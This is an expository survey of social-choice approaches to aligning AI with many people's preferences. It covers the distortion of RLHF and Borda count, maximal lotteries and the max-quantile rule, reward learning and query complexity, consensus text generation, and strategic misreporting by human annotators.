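People who want AI systems to maximise total welfare object that both forms of Borda count and the max-quantile rule ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. They think the Pell Grant should stay in because it matters so much to the students who need it. They measure a rule's failure by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the rule achieves with limited information.

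Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated this for RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 20% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, every comparison splits 50–50, because the people who value a choose it almost every time and the rest only lean against it. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20, while each other option has 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can distinguish a from the other options. Gölz and colleagues show that in this setting no rule can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),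 or about 2.5 at β = 5.

For Borda count, they proved an upper bound that grows with β² and is about 6.4 at β = 5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduced it to twice the minimum, or about 5.1, when people rank every option. Copeland's method has the same bound, so taking majority votes first need not make the worst case much worse.

RLHF can do far worse when developers limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, as they usually do. Suppose most comparisons involve a response c that the starting model almost never gives. Fitting the scores to those comparisons can put responses a and b, which are rarely compared with each other, in the wrong order. Because the limit keeps c rare, the trained model mostly chooses between a and b using those scores. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with β. The construction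 depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without one. Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026), so the exponential result may overstate the problem.

This line of work depends on everyone having the same β. If Ana chooses cleaning 99% of the time and Ben chooses gardening 60% of the time, the model assigns Ana the stronger preference, though she may just be more decisive. If each person has their own β, choices reveal utilities only up to an unknown scale, and comparing Ana with Ben raises the same difficulty that led Alamdari and colleagues to use quantiles.

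Ignoring intensity can lower total utility, though. If ten people each want a different action and one of them cares vastly more than the rest, the max-quantile rule picks each action 10% of the time and achieves about a tenth of the possible total. Whether that is a failure depends on whether anyone can verify that this person cares more. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who invented the Pell Grant case, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

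### Maximal lotteries and multiple reward models

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion, about 2.5, even when developers limit how far training may move the model. It skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two policies, in which the policy whose response more people prefer wins. For a single prompt and a fixed list of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over the responses that no other set beats on average.

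In the 23-voter example, the maximal lottery picks A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. C, which RLHF ranks first, is the least likely choice. The probabilities reflect the cycle in majority preferences, which a single ranking would hide. Adding exact clones of an option doesn't distort the lottery either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can change it, however close they are to exact.

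The lottery does not protect minorities. If 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, it always chooses A, while the max-quantile rule would divide the time equally. Nash learning therefore suits designers who trust majorities and want a sensible answer when majorities conflict, but it is a poor choice for those who want to guarantee everyone something.

A different approach keeps several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which shares four authors with the survey, looks for a small set of reward functions that splits the way people do. If 60% of annotators prefer y to z, then about 60% of the functions should score y higher. One function per annotator would match every split exactly, but far fewer are enough if some error is allowed. For an average error of ε, the number needed grows no faster than 1/ε. Developers don't have to know which annotator gave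 which answer.

Developers can train a separate policy on each reward function and let users choose between them or see several answers at once. This is the best option when people don't have to share a result. When they must share one, someone still has to combine the policies. Picking a policy at random resembles random dictatorship, a voting rule that follows a randomly chosen voter. Alipour and Goyal show that this rule's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options.

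Policy aggregation could then treat each reward function as a person, but reward functions that match the pairwise splits may not resemble real people. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is the natural compromise. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but the compromise is A. A calibrated set of reward functions could match either population, so a rule that looks for compromise might choose the wrong answer.

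### Objections to aggregating preferences at all

Some philosophers and AI researchers think all these methods are wrong to start from preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They would have the people affected negotiate standards suited to an AI system's role, such as that of an assistant, and align the system with those standards. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), likewise want AI systems to follow principles that come from a fair process and that developers can justify to everyone affected.

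Policy aggregation is open to this objection because it accepts any reward function. Alamdari and colleagues say that reward functions may include people's "subjective beliefs" as well as their values. Someone who wrongly believes a warehouse is full of explosives has the same claim on the inspector's time as someone who is right, and so does someone who wants a rival's warehouse to go uninspected.

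Social choice theorists can reply that people also disagree about standards and principles, and must settle those disagreements somehow. Halpern and colleagues make this point about written constitutions for AI, which also aggregate people's preferences, but over principles rather than responses. The reply shows that a collective decision is unavoidable, but not that it should count every preference as it stands. Deliberation can change people's minds, and a fair process can exclude some demands before anyone votes.

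Designers can also combine the two approaches. A negotiated rule such as "inspect every warehouse at least 5% of the time" is a linear constraint, so designers can remove policies that violate it from the polytope before aggregating. Everyone is still guaranteed a quantile of at least 1/e among the remaining policies, because those policies also form a convex solid.

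## Learning people's rewards, scaling up and preventing strategic reporting

These guarantees apply to the reward functions that designers feed into the method. If those functions are wrong, a policy can reach a high quantile for everyone under those functions and still serve everyone badly.

### What behaviour reveals

In a footnote, Alamdari and colleagues assume that designers can accurately recover each person's reward function by observing their behaviour. The technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards that would make that behaviour optimal. Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards, which isn't needed to calculate quantiles, but it can also leave much else about the rewards unknown.

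Suppose Ana's robot can clean, garden or idle, and Ana always chooses cleaning. Her rewards for the three could be (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0, 0.9), since cleaning is best either way. Always gardening has a quantile of 0.9 for her under the first set of rewards and 0 under the second. A designer who wrongly assumes the first set could give Ana her worst policy while recording it as one of her top 10%.

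Some gaps in the data are harmless. If Ben earns a point whenever the robot enters the kitchen and loses one whenever it leaves, these cancel out over time, so every policy's average return stays the same. Designers can't always detect such differences, but they don't need to. The harmful gaps concern policies that people never choose, which often include compromises. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that rewards learned from behaviour may distinguish only the best behaviour from the rest.

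People's mistakes can help us estimate their rewards if the mistakes follow a known pattern. Suppose Ana cleans 50% of the time, gardens 45% and idles 5%, and the probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to its reward. Her reward is then 0.11 lower for gardening than for cleaning, and 2.3 lower for idling. On a scale where idling is 0 and cleaning is 1, gardening scores about 0.95. But this estimate is wrong if she gardens only out of habit.

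Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead ask people to compare trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw and did. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ in how much weight they give it. Their algorithm learns one reward function per value and one set of weights per group of similar people. This is more efficient than learning a separate function for each person, but it treats all members of a group as identical. The max-quantile rule would then protect the typical member of each group and could fail to protect someone who fits no group.

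### How many questions are enough?

*Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, 2024) studies how much designers can learn from a few questions. It represents people and options as points in space, where a greater distance means a person likes an option less. Here distortion is the total distance from everyone to the chosen option, divided by the smallest total for any option. If each person compares t pairs out of m options, no method can guarantee a distortion below m/t − 1. With 100 options and 10 comparisons each, that bound is 9.

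The proof is a counting argument. Each person's ten comparisons cover at most 20 of the 100 options, so some option is shown to no more than 20% of the people. The others, at least 80%, would give the same answers whether they loved that option or hated it.

Ebadian and colleagues also give a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit and questions each person only once. One group of people picks a winner from t + 1 options, the next group chooses among that winner and t new options, and so on. In the example, this method guarantees a distortion of at most 61. If designers must fix all the questions in advance, the best possible distortion grows in proportion to m²/t instead of m/t.

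Another approach is to ask people how much they value some of the options. In *Every Bit Helps*, Ebadian and Shah (2025) study how to match n people to n items when designers know everyone's ranking and can also ask each person how much a few items are worth. Two such questions per person were already known to reduce distortion to the order of √n, and Ebadian and Shah extend this to n^(1/λ) with λ questions. For 10,000 people, distortion would be about 100 with two questions and 10 with four, ignoring constant factors. For voting over m options, *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) shows that no deterministic method using λ questions per person can do better than the order of m^(1/λ). But the answers are useful here only if everyone's numbers are on the same scale, which is the assumption policy aggregation was designed to avoid.

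With infinitely many policies, a limit of m/t − 1 would be hopeless. But preferences over policies have a simple structure, because a person's return is the dot product of the policy's shares and the person's rewards. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) use the same structure for chatbot responses. They describe each response by d features and each person by d weights on those features, and assume that designers can pose a comparison that tests any combination of features.

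One comparison per person is then enough to estimate the average weights, and so to find the response with the highest average utility. The number of people needed grows in proportion to d. But one comparison per person reveals nothing about how people disagree. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite set, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever they disagree about. Two comparisons per person are enough, at least in principle, to recover the whole distribution of weights.

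That is nearly what policy aggregation needs. Its rules treat everyone alike, so designers have to know which reward functions occur and how often, but not whose they are. They also have to know which two answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't record this.

The difficulty is the number of people required. Statisticians recover the finer details of a distribution by estimating its moments, which are averages of products of the weights. For the fourth moment, the proven upper bound on the number of people grows with (d + 1)^14 if each person answers two questions, but only with d² if each answers four. A better method may need fewer people. A handful of people with unusual views barely affect an average, so these estimates can miss them. Missing them matters much less for Borda count, which adds up quantiles, than for the max-quantile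 rule, which depends on whoever is worst off.

Richer questions could reduce the burden. Ge and colleagues show that a single question about whether someone strongly prefers one response can also reveal the whole distribution, though they don't say how many people it would take. Halpern and colleagues point to similar results for asking people to pick the best of three, and to evidence that the time someone takes to answer carries information about how strong their preference is.

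*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) provides the most relevant result for recovering one person's rewards in full. When there is only one state, a policy is a lottery over actions. The method asks a person to accept or reject lotteries, and locates the flat boundary between those they accept and those they reject. The number of questions is proportional to m log(1/ε), where m is the number of actions and ε is the precision. The boundary is one of the slices along which the person's return is constant. Since all the slices are parallel, finding one determines the person's ranking of every policy, which is all that is needed to compute quantiles.

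However, even for one person, the number of questions must grow in proportion to m. The occupancy polytope in the warehouse experiment has 1,215 dimensions, so a similar method would probably need thousands of answers from each person unless a few features can describe what people care about.

The same experiment could show how much errors in the estimated rewards matter. Its reward functions are known, so researchers could simulate each person's behaviour or answers, estimate the rewards from that data, run the rules on the estimates, and score the resulting policies with the true rewards. If the max-quantile rule kept its lead with, say, fifty answers per person, the assumption of accurate rewards would look much less worrying.

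### From thousands of states to language models

Alamdari and colleagues write that they first doubted that voting rules could be practical for policies, but that their results settle this concern. They add that going "beyond thousands of agents, states, and actions" will require better algorithms. Problems reach that size quickly. Each additional warehouse triples the number of states, so ten warehouses would have 59,049 states and eleven actions, and the linear program would need a variable for each of the roughly 650,000 state–action pairs.

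Estimating quantiles can also be hard, even with one state. Suppose there are 200 actions and Ana likes only one of them. The share of random policies that take her action at least a fraction x of the time is (1 − x)^199, which is about 0.8 in a billion for x = 10%. In a sample of 500,000 random policies, as in the warehouse experiment, the best one for Ana would typically take her action only about 6% of the time. Any policy that takes it more often would rank above the whole sample, so the estimates could not distinguish a policy that takes it 10% of the time from one that always takes it.

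To go beyond their sample, Alamdari and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's returns. The curve assigns different values to policies that are better than any in the sample, but the sample can't be used to check those values. This may not matter when people want very different things, since a compromise might fall within the sampled range. But if most policies are bad for everyone, the choice is among policies outside that range.

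This weakness comes from simple sampling, not from quantiles themselves. Designers could instead sample in stages. They would draw random policies, keep the half that Ana likes best, draw new policies from the region that half occupies, and repeat. Thirty stages would reach the top billionth. Designers would have to do this separately for each person and record each quantile's distance from 1, because rounding would otherwise make the top policies look equal.

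The random policies must also be uniform by volume. Picking random action probabilities in each state generally gives a different distribution, because how often the agent visits a state depends on what it does in other states. The paper does not specify which sampling method it used. The choice affects the measured quantiles, though it may not change which rule appears fairest.

For language models, the number of possible policies is far larger. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, offer a way to handle this number when the aim is to write one statement for people with different opinions. They treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Each person is represented by their own language model, which could be a general model prompted with their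 opinion. The probability this model gives to a token serves as the person's reward, so nobody has to infer rewards separately.

An ordinary language model proposes a short list of tokens at each step, which removes most of the gibberish that makes uniform sampling useless for chatbots. Blair and Larson then list every statement that the proposed tokens allow and find the lottery over statements that maximises Nash welfare. This lottery is in the ex-ante core, meaning that no group can use its proportional share of the probability to make one member better off without making another worse off. Ten people out of a hundred, for instance, could control only 10% of the lottery. Blair and Larson calculate the probability of each next token from this lottery, which gives a policy with the same guarantee.

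They checked the guarantee on a tree with three choices at each of four steps, which has only 81 complete statements. A tree with 40 such steps would have about 10^19, so for realistic text they search for a single statement that maximises the lowest score across people. In their tests, this gave the worst-off person a better result than the methods they compared it with, including the Habermas Machine, which generates complete statements and then has people vote on them. But the guarantee for lotteries does not apply to this search.

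The search also brings back a problem that quantiles were meant to solve. It compares log probabilities from different people's models, so the result depends on how confident each model is as well as on what each person wants. Designers could instead sample complete statements from the ordinary language model and measure the share that each person likes less than a given candidate. This would adapt quantiles to fluent text, but the 1/e guarantee would no longer follow, because its proof requires uniform volume in a convex solid. A fairly small experiment could show how many statements such a sample would need.

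### Can people gain by lying?

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone reports their preferences honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Any strategyproof voting rule that always picks a single winner from at least three possible winners is a dictatorship. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 23-voter example, C beats B by one point under Borda count. If two of the nine people who rank B, C, A pretended to rank C last, C would lose two points and B, their favourite, would win.

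Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for policy aggregation. The economist Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule for choosing lotteries must be a random dictatorship if it always picks an option that is everyone's favourite. When there is only one state, a policy is a lottery over actions, so Hylland's theorem settles that case, apart from complications with ties.

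A random dictatorship can be fair in that everyone has the same chance of getting their favourite, but it is bad at compromise. Suppose cleaning, gardening and idling are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 0.9 and 1 to Ben. A coin toss between their favourites gives each 0.5 on average, while gardening would give each 0.9.

The theorem doesn't apply to some problems with several states. If there are two actions in each state and the agent's choices don't affect which state comes next, a separate majority vote in each state is strategyproof. Any general proof of the conjecture would have to exclude such cases, just as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem excludes elections with two candidates.

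The max-quantile rule is easy to manipulate even in a small example. Ana now wants only cleaning, Ben wants only gardening, and neither values idling. If both are honest, the robot spends half its time cleaning and half gardening. Suppose Ben instead claims that idling is worth half as much to him as gardening. Many random policies include a lot of idling, so he appears to like them more, and a given amount of gardening beats fewer of them. The rule therefore assigns more gardening to compensate.

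If b is the share of time spent gardening, Ana's quantile is 1 − b² and Ben's apparent quantile is 1 − 2(1 − b)². The two are equal when b = 2 − √2, so gardening rises from 50% to 58.6%. If Ben claims that idling is almost as good as gardening, gardening's share rises to nearly 70.7%, the same gain he would get by adding a clone of gardening to the list of actions. The result would be the same if 99 people wanted cleaning, because the max-quantile rule doesn't depend on how many people share a preference.

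Lying can also backfire. If Ana and Ben both claim that idling is worth more than half as much as their favourite, idling looks like the best compromise, so the robot idles all the time, which is worthless to both.

Alamdari and colleagues reply that manipulation would be difficult if designers learned rewards from behaviour, because a person would have to act so that the inferred rewards shifted the final policy in their favour. This is plausible for the warehouses, where the person would have to plan a false pattern of behaviour across 243 states. It is less convincing for Ben. Suppose his choices follow the e-to-the-reward formula, with his rewards multiplied by 5. An honest Ben would idle about 0.7% of the time. To make idling look half as good as gardening, he would have to idle about 7.5% of the time while the designers were watching, a small sacrifice for more gardening afterwards.

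The defence also conflicts with the best remedy for uncertain rewards, which is to ask people questions instead of watching what they do. Honest answers reveal preferences that behaviour hides, but asking also makes lying easier, because people give up nothing by answering falsely.

### What strategyproof training costs

RLHF relies on people's answers, so this problem affects it directly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences can be manipulated. For one of them, which maximises average welfare, a single dishonest annotator can in the worst case reduce welfare almost to zero by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

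Preventing all manipulation also limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare. For ten annotators that is 10%, and more data does not raise the limit. The proof turns each RLHF problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A method that always follows one annotator does badly when the others all want the opposite.

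This is a worst-case result, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by adding assumptions. Their algorithm estimates each annotator's weights on a set of features, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under a cautious reading of the remaining uncertainty. Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. If five people give formality weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the last person claims 300 instead, the median stays at 1 while the average rises to 60.

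The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. The shortfall in welfare also disappears as n and the number of annotators, k, increase, but n must increase faster. One term in the bound on the shortfall falls with 1/√k, while another grows with k/√n, so a larger group needs more answers from each member.

The main assumption is that a policy can set each feature independently of the others, so the possible combinations form a box. With perfect estimates, the algorithm then amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and a bare majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. Policy aggregation rarely satisfies this assumption. The robot can't garden more without cleaning or idling less, and an agent that inspects one warehouse leaves the other four unattended.
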